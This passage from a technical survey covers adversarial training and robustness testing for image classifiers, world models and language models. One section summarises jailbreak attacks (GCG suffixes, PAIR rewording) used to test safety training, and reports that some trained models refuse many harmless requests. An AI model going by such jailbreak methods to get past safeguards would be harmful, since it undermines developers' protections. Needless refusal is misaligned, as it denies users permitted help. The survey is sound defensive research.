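The gains under attack are modest. On Fashion-MNIST, a simple penalty on weight size achieved about two thirds of the gain and did better on clean and noisy images. The MNIST network is also a poor baseline, because even the small networks described earlier classify about 99% of clean digits correctly.

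Bungert and colleagues prove that if the optimisation is exact and its solutions converge, then as λ goes to zero the network approaches the fit to the training data that has the smallest Lipschitz constant. As λ grows without limit, the network approaches a constant function. Neither theorem covers the stored pairs or the one-step updates, and they leave convergence guarantees for the algorithm to future work.

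### A random neighbour instead of a search

The newest method returns to random pairs. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add Gaussian noise to each training image x to get one neighbour y, and penalise

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²·‖x − y‖²)

Here φ is the part of the network before the final classification layer. Its output, the embedding, has 16 numbers for MNIST and 64 for CIFAR-10. If φ has Lipschitz constant L near x, and changing the embedding by up to m doesn't change the final layer's prediction, then changing the input by up to m/L doesn't change the prediction either. Each neighbour adds one forward pass, plus a backward pass for the penalty, so training should take about twice as long as usual.

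The next table shows how often the sampled pairs still violated the constraint after training with L = 0.032, along with clean accuracy. Imagenette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

| Penalty weight λ | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Imagenette (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 / 98.5 | 100 / 78.1 | 98 / 76.4 |
| 10 | 25 / 98.3 | 95 / 75.5 | 55 / 66.5 |
| 100 | 4 / 98.1 | 40 / 67.0 | 13 / 30.7 |

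Khan and colleagues chose λ = 10, so nearly every sampled pair on CIFAR-10 still has a ratio above L. They state that m/L is not a certified radius and that their measured ratios are a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

The gap between the measured ratio and the local Lipschitz constant can be estimated. Suppose φ is close to linear around x, with slope matrix J. If y is x plus Gaussian noise in d dimensions, the average of ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² ÷ ‖x − y‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J divided by d. With n embedding outputs, the steepest slope is then between √(d/n) and √d times the typical measured ratio, or 7 to 28 times on MNIST. The mean ratio of 0.028 after training is therefore consistent with a local Lipschitz constant anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The penalty has some effect despite using random pairs because, with a small enough L, it keeps all of J small, including its steepest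 direction.

The best results came from combining the penalty with a final layer that compares the embedding to one stored example, or prototype, per class. On MNIST, this network kept about 53% accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.2, while every network trained without the penalty fell to almost zero. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2% against a 40-step search at the larger budget of 0.3, though the two networks differ in more than the training method. On CIFAR-10, Khan and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find the smallest Euclidean change that flips the label. The average was 0.194 for the prototype network with or without the penalty.

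They also report that the attack in their preliminary experiments mistakenly maximised the full training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty, which made the network look much more robust than it was. An attack on labels should use only the classification loss.

### Cost and evidence compared

The third column counts forward and backward passes per training image, where ordinary training needs one.

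| Method | How it finds the pair | Passes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | K steps that move both points | K + 2 | 98.6–100% constraint security under PGD |
| Terjék | One gradient from a random offset | about 3 | Critic's slope about 5, target 1 |
| Bungert and colleagues | Stored pairs, one step per batch | depends on the number of pairs | MNIST accuracy under PGD from 25% to 36% |
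| Khan and colleagues | Random noise | about 2 | MNIST accuracy under PGD from near 0% to 53% |

The last two rows use different attacks and networks, so they don't show that random noise works better than stored pairs. None of these studies compares the methods on the same network with the same constraint, so it is unclear how much a longer search improves the result.

No version guarantees the constraint, because each one checks only some pairs. Guaranteeing it requires either a formal verifier or layers with a fixed Lipschitz constant. A different translation from logic to loss, such as the more recent Quantitative Linear Logic, would still require one of these.

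### Choosing L

For a controller, the Lipschitz constant L can come from the specification. If the specification allows a sensor error of 0.1 to change the output by at most 0.02, then L = 0.02 ÷ 0.1 = 0.2. Rescaling the inputs or outputs, including by changing their units, changes L.

A classifier's Lipschitz constant L is not meaningful on its own, because dividing all the class scores by ten also divides L by ten without changing any label. Robustness depends on the top class's lead relative to L. The MNIST constraint in *DL2* uses L = 0.1. A corner of the 0.3 cube is 8.4 from its centre in Euclidean distance, so the lead of one class over another can shrink by √2 × 0.1 × 8.4, or about 1.2, between the centre and a corner. The same constraint allows an average lead of only about 0.9. Even if the constraint held everywhere, it would not prove that a typical digit keeps its label throughout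 the cube.

Khan and colleagues face a related problem, because a smaller L also shrinks the distances in the embedding, so the protected radius m/L need not grow. They tried nine values of L from 0 to 1. At 0.7 and above, the penalty was almost always zero, which shows only that random directions are rarely that steep. At 0.032 and below, the results barely differed from those at L = 0, so they chose 0.032. At that setting, the penalty pushes slopes down in general but does little to enforce a specific limit.

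Terjék suggests setting the Lipschitz constant K by hand or calculating it from labelled data as the largest ratio of label difference to input difference over all training pairs. A network that fits every label exactly cannot have a Lipschitz constant smaller than this ratio. However, a single pair of nearly identical inputs with different labels makes the ratio very large. Yang and colleagues had to remove such images from SVHN before measuring distances between its classes.

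During training, Terjék tracks how many examples in each batch violate the constraint. If almost all do, K is too small or the penalty is too weak. If almost none do, the penalty may be too strong, K may be too large, or the search may be missing violations. Running more search steps can help tell these cases apart. When a specification sets L, the penalty weight and the search can change but L cannot, because a network trained with a larger L meets a different requirement.

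## Experiments on language models and world models

PGD needs an input that can change by a small amount in any direction. Pixel values and sensor readings can change this way, but text cannot. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them. An attacker who appends 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10^90 strings to choose from.

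A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector. PGD can perturb these embeddings because the loss has a gradient with respect to them. The perturbed vectors almost never match a token, so nobody could type them as text. Training on them is useful only if the resulting robustness carries over to real text.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested whether it does. Each of their training examples has a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. Ten search steps look for a change δ to the embeddings of x that makes ŷ more likely. Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), then minimises

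log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ) − log p(ordinary answer | ordinary prompt)

The last term is meant to stop the model from refusing everything. Their second method, CAPO, has no such term and instead compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model. In both methods the search uses only ŷ while training also uses y, so, as with BETA, Danskin's theorem does not justify the weight update.

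The results in the table are percentages. GCG is the gradient-guided attack on real tokens described earlier. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewords the request. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25 | 40 | 97.5 | 69.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5 | 40 | 65 | 67.3 |
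| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 90 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5 | 90 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 100 | 50.7 |
| Gemma-2B | None | 70 | 27.5 | 100 | 38.9 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 12.5 | 100 | 37.5 |

The resistance from CAT carried over to GCG, but CAT did little or nothing against rewording. The gain against GCG required searching for attacks during training, because Gemma trained with the same kind of loss but no attack became only 2.5 points more resistant. Each attack figure comes from 40 requests, so 2.5 points is one request.

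MMLU scores can hide needless refusals because the test is usually run without the chat template. When Xhonneux and colleagues restored the template, a Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217 of 5,700 questions. A model trained with R2D2, which searches over real tokens with GCG, refused 308. They also noticed that both kinds of model tended to refuse blunt commands, even harmless ones, but to answer the same requests when worded politely.

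They also report a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why the resistance carries over. However, its simplified model has continuous inputs and a linear embedding, so the theory does not cover the step from vectors to tokens.

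R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to attack one prompt, because GCG tries 512 candidate texts at each of five steps, while CAT needs only 20 passes. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count 299 times fewer passes for CAPO than for R2D2, and their totals imply 708 times fewer for CAT. Part of the reduction comes from attacking 8 prompts per update instead of 32 and making fewer than half as many updates.

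The saving in money is much smaller. *MixAT* (2025) lists 16 hours on eight GPUs for R2D2, or about $192, and 6 hours 40 minutes on two GPUs for CAT, or about $20. The saving is probably smaller partly because a GPU can test many candidate texts in parallel but must run PGD steps one after another.

### Perturbing internal activations

A language model passes its embeddings through dozens of layers, and PGD can also perturb the activations, which are the vectors each layer outputs. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, call training against these perturbations latent adversarial training (LAT). They reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so training there might remove unwanted behaviour more thoroughly.

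Their search perturbs four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate Euclidean limit on the perturbation at each layer, and only at the prompt's token positions. It pushes the model towards a harmful answer and away from a refusal. A version that only pushed the model away from refusals gave much less protection against GCG and against attacks that supply the opening of the answer.

On Llama-3-8B, the second kind of attack succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model. Ordinary training on refusals reduced this to 13.5%, and adding embedding and latent perturbations reduced it to 6.8%. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9% with refusal training and to 0.9% with the perturbations. Most of the improvement against these two attacks therefore came from refusal training, which requires no search for perturbations. PAIR's success rate, however, rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal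 training, then fell to 3.3% with the perturbations. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its MMLU score fell by 2.5 points.

The contribution of the latent perturbations themselves is harder to see. On Llama-2, embedding perturbations without latent ones had already cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%, which left little to improve.

By the paper's count, training with perturbations takes nine times as many passes as refusal training, and R2D2 takes 6,558 times as many. R2D2 used only about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT, which also suggests that pass counts exaggerate the gap.

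The success rates also depend on which automatic grader judges the answers. With a different grader, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

### A budget with no meaning in words

People can look at an image perturbed by 8/255 and confirm that nothing important has changed, but they can't check a perturbed embedding this way. Xhonneux and colleagues limit the change to each token's embedding, in Euclidean distance, to a fraction ε of the average embedding length. They give fractions of 0.05 to 0.1, although their list of settings has 0.3 for two CAT models. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, so even 0.3 is far too little to turn one into the other.

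*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computed the maximum-norm distance from each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 token embeddings to its nearest neighbour. The median distance was 0.106 and the minimum was 0.030. The paper's perturbation budget was 0.001 to 0.002, which is too small to turn any token's embedding into another's.

A perturbation ball that excludes every word swap can still contain stronger attacks, because it lets every position change at once. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compares its perturbation budget with the distances for typos, synonyms and antonyms, and finds that the budget is smaller than the distance for a typical typo. According to the paper, these comparisons give only an order of magnitude and certify nothing about attacks on real tokens.

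The scale of a learned space is arbitrary too. If training can change the embeddings, it can also lengthen them, so a perturbation of fixed size ε has less effect. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), an early work on perturbed word embeddings, normalises the embeddings to prevent this. Fixed budgets for perturbing latent activations may have the same weakness, since training changes the layers that produce the activations.

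Activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, so Sheshadri and colleagues call a round ball "arguably unnatural". In one experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, they stretched the ball to match the spread of the activations. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability.

The effect of raising ε is unclear. Xhonneux and colleagues write that larger values of ε gave more robustness and less general ability, but their appendix describes the opposite. As ε increased to 0.1, resistance to GCG fell and the MMLU score rose from 0 to about 0.39. The comparison included only seven models, and the training weight β also varied.

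Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, set the perturbation bound ε to infinity and limit the attack by the number of steps, K. Projection then has no effect, and the reachable region grows with K and the step size α, so K controls both the range of the search and its thoroughness. Some limit is still necessary, because when Xhonneux and colleagues ran the attack without one until it converged, it broke every model, including the adversarially trained ones.

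### Later tests and mixed attacks

*MixAT* re-tested the earlier methods with seven kinds of attack and counted a request as broken if at least one attack succeeded. The table shows its results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent. The last column is the share of 250 harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Training | GCG success | PAIR success | At least one success | Harmless requests answered |
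|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| CAT | 7.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| LAT, released model | 0.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| LAT, retrained | 17.5 | 37.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| Rewordings only | 52.5 | 22.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| MixAT | 22.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |

The researchers confirmed CAT's gains against GCG, but found that it gave no protection against PAIR and made the model refuse half of the harmless requests. The released LAT model did much better, though they could not reproduce it with the published code.

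MixAT rewords the harmful request in half of the training batches, then runs the embedding search around the reworded version. Its other settings follow CAT, so the improvement from 82.5% to 25.0% comes mainly from where the search is centred. Training on rewordings and embedding perturbations in separate batches was less effective, at 37.5%. Preparing all the attacks in advance on the original model raised the figure to 52.5%, which supports generating new attacks as the model changes.

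The paper describes the result as a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. That holds for Zephyr, where MixAT answered 74% of the harmless requests, compared with 50% for CAT, and attacks succeeded on 15% of the harmful ones, compared with 67.5% for CAT. On Llama-3 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, however, MixAT refused about 60% of the harmless requests, more than CAT did.

MixAT took less training time than CAT, but only because it used 300 updates instead of 760. Adding GCG attacks to a tenth of the examples reduced the Llama-3 figure further, to 15%, and raised the cost from about $8 to $64.

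*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, May 2026) introduces WARDEN, a method that keeps the search and the budget unchanged but gives more weight to examples with high loss. The weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ concentrates training on the hardest examples. On Mistral-7B, WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT. One Llama-3 version reached 0%, but it answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. The tests did not include PAIR, the attack that CAT resisted least, so the low averages are weak evidence that the models resist reworded requests.

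Hu and colleagues point out that adversarially trained models still fail when someone rewords a request by putting it in the past tense or translating it. To address this, they use a diffusion language model to write 1,000 prompts that could lead to each harmful answer, keep the 16 most effective, and run the embedding search around those. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods. However, one of their test attacks uses the same generator as the training data, so that test favours their method.

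Chen, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that a search for one prescribed harmful answer exposes the model to too narrow a range of failures. Their search learns several directions of fixed length at an early layer, without a target answer. These directions cause shifts at a deeper layer, and the search maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of those shifts. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles, so the search favours large shifts that differ from one another. Chen and colleagues report better resistance to attacks without excessive refusals.

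### World models for planning

A world model predicts how an action will change a robot's surroundings. A planner can then improve a sequence of actions by gradient descent on the predicted distance to a goal, but this often fails because the planner finds actions that exploit errors in the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial training to make the model's gradients more reliable, not to defend against an attacker.

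The world model works on a compressed description of camera images, and the search perturbs both this description and the action to increase the prediction error. It takes one signed step of 1.25ε from a random start, the setting that Wong and colleagues found to work for images. Planning success rose from 68% to 98% in a maze and from 42% to 76% with a simulated arm. Extra training on trajectories produced by the planner helped in the maze but not in the two other tasks tested.

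They also compared the single step with longer PGD searches:

| Search steps | Maze: minutes per epoch | Maze: success (%) | Wall: minutes per epoch | Wall: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 94 | 14 | 94 |
| 2 | 165 | 96 | 20 | 90 |
| 3 | 201 | 94 | 24 | 94 |

Three steps took 1.7 times as long as one and brought no consistent benefit, but the comparison could easily miss a small gain. With 50 test runs per task, as in the main experiments, each run accounts for two percentage points. The paper's main results for the one-step method are 98% and 96%, so results for the same method varied about as much as results across different values of K.

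Each budget is a multiple of the standard deviation of the quantity being perturbed. The image description, the robot's own position readings and the actions have different scales, so Agrawal and colleagues give the image description a larger budget than the other two. The image budget was 0.05 for pushing a block and 0.20 for the maze, although both tasks used the same image encoder.

Planning got worse when the image perturbation budget was too large, perhaps because the perturbed description no longer matched the scene. On the Wall task, performance did not differ consistently among smaller budgets. These went down to zero, meaning no perturbation, so some of the gain on that task may come from the additional training.

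### Rules for K and ε outside images

The ten-step search has spread from images to language models largely by custom. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) follows Xhonneux and colleagues in training GPT-2 with ten steps and budgets of 5–10% of the mean embedding length. But in Xhonneux and colleagues' own test on Gemma, one-step training lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps, though it reduced general ability slightly more. The difference is four requests out of 40, on one model and against one attack, so it does not show that one step is better, but it does make ten steps hard to justify without a comparison on the task at hand.

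One-step adversarial training can collapse on images, and neither the Gemma test nor the world-model study rules out a similar collapse. Planning success might not reveal it, but a short PGD test in the perturbed space would.

The rule for choosing the step size α also depends on the norm. Xhonneux and colleagues combine signed steps with a Euclidean limit. A signed step of α moves a vector of k numbers by α·√k, so with 4,096 numbers per token, ten steps of 0.0001 cover at most 0.064. The length of the model's embeddings determines whether this is enough to reach the edge of the ball, so copying α and the number of steps K from another model can leave much of the ball out of reach.

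Values of ε transfer least well. A fraction of the embedding length or of the standard deviation gives a sensible starting range, but the best fraction differs between models and tasks. The drone controller's designers could base its limits on physical ranges, but a learned space has none, so developers have to choose ε by its effects on real prompts, including harmless ones, or on completed plans.

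## Tests with attacks stronger than the training attack

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the inputs that one search finds, so repeating that search on test images can overstate robustness. Catastrophic overfitting is the extreme case, but smaller gaps are common. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that an adversarially trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of 87.57% on clean images, 60.12% under FGSM, 51.58% under 20-step PGD, 49.83% under 100-step PGD and 48.18% under AutoAttack. The model classifies 49.27% of images correctly under all four of FGSM, the two PGD attacks and the Carlini–Wagner attack. This is lower than its accuracy under any one of the four, because they succeed on somewhat different images.

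### Gradient masking

A gradient search fails when the gradient gives no useful direction, even if there are many adversarial examples nearby. This is called gradient masking, and large class scores alone can cause it. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 100 changes no predicted label, but it increases a lead of 1.1 over the runner-up class to 110. The runner-up then has a probability of about 10^−48, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero, so signed gradient steps do not change the input.

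Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network whose measured robustness depended heavily on the loss used in the attack. An attack using the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, but an attack using a loss that ignores the scale of the network's scores lowered it to 41.16%.

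Other defences mask gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and one of them, Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

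One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones. The encoding jumps from one pattern to the next, so it has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training from a reported 80% to 30%, well below the accuracy of PGD training without the encoding. For defences that randomise the input or the network, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws.

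Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
- Attacks that use no gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none.
- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate, or accuracy stays above zero even when the attack may change the image without limit.

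Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone broke it. Adversarial examples transferred from a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack reduced it only to 80%.

*Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of this checking using FOSC, the measure of how much further a search could raise the loss. It flagged 11 of 12 settings with known masking, but that result does not show how often the check raises false alarms.

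### AutoPGD's step size

A fixed step size can also make PGD miss an adversarial example. If we add 0.09 everywhere to the bent score from the worked example, PGD with steps of 0.04 still ends up alternating between x2 = 0.24 and x2 = 0.28, but the scores there are now 0.01 and 0.08, so it finds no mistake. A step of 0.01 from x2 = 0.24 would have found the adversarial example at the bend, x2 = 0.25, where the score is −0.01.

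Croce and Hein's AutoPGD, the APGD of earlier tables, shortens its steps when progress slows. It starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole cube, and adds momentum, so each move also keeps part of the previous one. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

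After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point so far. In a 100-step run the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so a long exploration comes before the finer search. The user chooses only the number of steps.

They also replaced the cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(correct class's score − highest wrong score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

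For scores of 10, 8 and 4, with the first class correct, DLR is −2/6, or about −0.33. Multiplying the scores by 100 leaves this value unchanged. DLR is positive only when the network misclassifies the input.

Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step-size rule. Across 43 networks, average accuracy under the best fixed-step version of PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy, and AutoPGD lowered this to 54.00%. Switching AutoPGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it further to 48.53%.

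### AutoAttack and the published figures

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- **AutoPGD on the cross-entropy**, with one run of 100 steps.
- **AutoPGD on a targeted DLR loss**, with 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again with nine target classes.
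- **Square Attack**, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without adjusting it to any of them. Accuracy under attack was lower than reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for 8. The accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero.

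No single component of the suite would have been enough. One network had 89.48% accuracy under AutoPGD on the cross-entropy loss but 0% under the full suite. AutoPGD on the targeted DLR loss was the most dependable component, and accuracy under it was never more than 12 points higher than under the best attack.

Most adversarially trained networks lost only a few points, but sometimes by enough to change a comparison. The table shows methods described earlier.

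| Training method | Dataset | Reported (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| YOPO | CIFAR-10 | 47.98 | 44.83 |
| Max-margin (MMA) | CIFAR-10 | 47.18 | 41.44 |
| Free | CIFAR-10 | 46.19 | 41.47 |
| One step, random start | CIFAR-10 | 46.06 | 43.21 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
| PGD | MNIST | 89.62 | 88.50 |
| One step, random start | MNIST | 88.77 | 82.93 |

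MMA training appeared to match PGD training on CIFAR-10, but under AutoAttack both it and free training are 2.6 points behind. On MNIST, training with one step had seemed nearly as good as training with 40, but the gap between the one-step and PGD networks grows from 0.9 points to 5.6. These two networks differ in more than their training attack, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap.

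Even the PGD-trained MNIST network shows a mild sign of gradient masking. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of AutoPGD reduced it only to 90.57%.

### Steps, restarts and when to stop

Tests can use a longer search than training because they run it far less often. Training on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with ten search steps takes 55 million pairs of forward and backward passes. Attacking the 10,000 test images with 100 steps and ten restarts takes at most 10 million. Missing an adversarial example also does more harm in a test, because it raises the reported accuracy rather than slightly weakening the example used for one training update.

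More steps alone may not make an attack much stronger. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few fixed-size steps, so they consider the step count a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Restarts, other losses and target classes may lead the search to different maxima.

A long PGD run can spend many of its steps repeating earlier ones. With a fixed step size and no momentum, PGD is deterministic once its starting point is chosen, so if it returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same loop forever. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that stores a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation and stops when one recurs. This version also stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, which typically takes about three steps on images where the attack succeeds.

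The tests covered 12 robust networks, with up to 1,000 attack steps per image. The stopping rule gave exactly the same robust accuracy as the full runs while removing 42–92% of the steps on ImageNet and 46–96% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it removed about 96% for two networks but under 2% for the other two, whose searches rarely fell into a loop.

Once PGD enters a loop, this search will find nothing more, but the ball may still contain an adversarial example. In the shifted example above, the rule would stop PGD at its fifth step without finding the mistake at the bend. PGD also missed adversarial examples for MixedNUTS, an ImageNet defence that combines two networks. MixedNUTS kept 67.52% accuracy under 1,000-step PGD, but its robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard is 58.50%. For the other four ImageNet networks, accuracy under PGD was within one percentage point of the leaderboard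 figure.

Doldo and colleagues also argue that plain PGD often beats AutoPGD, but their evidence is doubtful. They report 69.35% accuracy under 500-step AutoPGD for a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy Croce and Hein's 100-step run had already reduced to 61.74%, so the newer AutoPGD runs were probably faulty.

### RobustBench standings in May 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, maintain a public ranking based on AutoAttack. To keep masked gradients out, they generally accept only networks that have nonzero input gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop when they classify. These were the leaders in May 2026:

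| Dataset and budget | Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | about 197 | 78.62 | 59.68 |

The first network is the largest from Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study and was trained on 300 million generated images as well as the CIFAR-10 photographs. The ImageNet leader is a transformer trained with MIMIR, a method based on masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images. It leads the next Swin-L network by only 0.12 points.

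The ranking has changed little since 2024. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) took 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from it, the newest of which dated from 2024. The first-place network may therefore not be the best result available in 2026.

A standard attack can overestimate a network's robustness, as it does for MeanSparse, the second-placed CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench. MeanSparse adds an operation to the leading network after training. According to RobustBench, the modified network has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. Under AutoPGD combined with BPDA, the figure is 73.10%, slightly less than the network had without the added operation. RobustBench therefore ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, and invites attacks adapted to particular defences.

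A high rank also holds only for the stated perturbation budget. In an example from Croce and colleagues, three adversarially trained networks correctly classified 22–39% of CIFAR-10 images in heavy simulated fog, compared with 74% for an ordinary network. Adversarial training helps, however, on average across many kinds of corruption.

### PGD search paths

An attack test normally records only whether each search for an adversarial example succeeded. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asked whether the path of the search contains more information. Durgule trained three versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, one without adversarial training, one with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.1, and one with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.2. The table shows their accuracy under 20-step PGD with three restarts.

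| Training | Clean (%) | Test ε = 0.1 (%) | Test ε = 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

Durgule then recorded single searches on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The two PGD-trained networks had similar average final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness and that the number of steps before the first mistake distinguishes the networks better.

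The loss comparison does not support that conclusion. The reported paths are from searches at ε = 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust, so we would expect similar losses. A fair test would compare paths at ε = 0.2.

At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained with a budget of 0.2. The second network was still slightly more robust, even when tested at the smaller budget. Low gradient alignment accompanies catastrophic overfitting, but by itself it does not show that a network is weak.

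### An audit with planted training examples

Robust accuracy is an average, so it can hide groups of inputs that are much easier to attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026), Jung and Szyller tried to expose such inputs by planting them. To make these canaries, they chose training images that a reference network placed close to a decision boundary and relabelled each one as the network's second choice. After adversarially training a new network on the altered dataset, they kept the canaries it had learned to misclassify and used 20-step PGD to look for a change to each image that would make the network predict the true label.

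The next table gives results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 1% canaries and a budget of 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified examples.

| Training | Robust accuracy (%) | Ordinary attack success (%) | Canaries learned (%) | Learned canaries restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.31 | 36.82 | 67.40 | 91.10 |
| MART | 52.72 | 35.49 | 80.60 | 88.59 |
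| TRADES | 49.79 | 38.65 | 98.00 | 64.29 |

With PGD training, a budget of only 4/255 restored 61% of the learned canaries. The audit also distinguishes between methods whose robust accuracies are within three points of one another.

But attacking a canary is easier than an ordinary attack, because it pushes the image back towards its true class, which the rest of the training data supports, and away from a label that the network had to memorise. With TRADES, attacks restored the true class of 52% of canaries even when the images and labels were chosen at random, while ordinary attacks succeeded 39% of the time. Much of the gap therefore comes from the false labels rather than from finding naturally weak images. The 91% shows how fragile these memorised exceptions are, and does not estimate how often an attacker would succeed on real inputs.

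Jung and Szyller also audited two methods that come with certificates. The canaries had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images, but no attack succeeded inside a certified radius.

### Violations found and violations missed

One adversarial example proves that a network is not robust at that input, because anyone can run the network on the example and check the size of the change. A failed attack doesn't rule out that another attack would succeed. Athalye and colleagues therefore point out that a defender must show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

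The same holds for a Lipschitz constraint, but AutoAttack can't test one directly because its losses depend on labels. A tester could use AutoPGD to maximize the constraint violation, before the cut-off at zero is applied, and compare the result with random pairs. If random pairs violate the constraint on inputs where AutoPGD finds no violation, the search is too weak.

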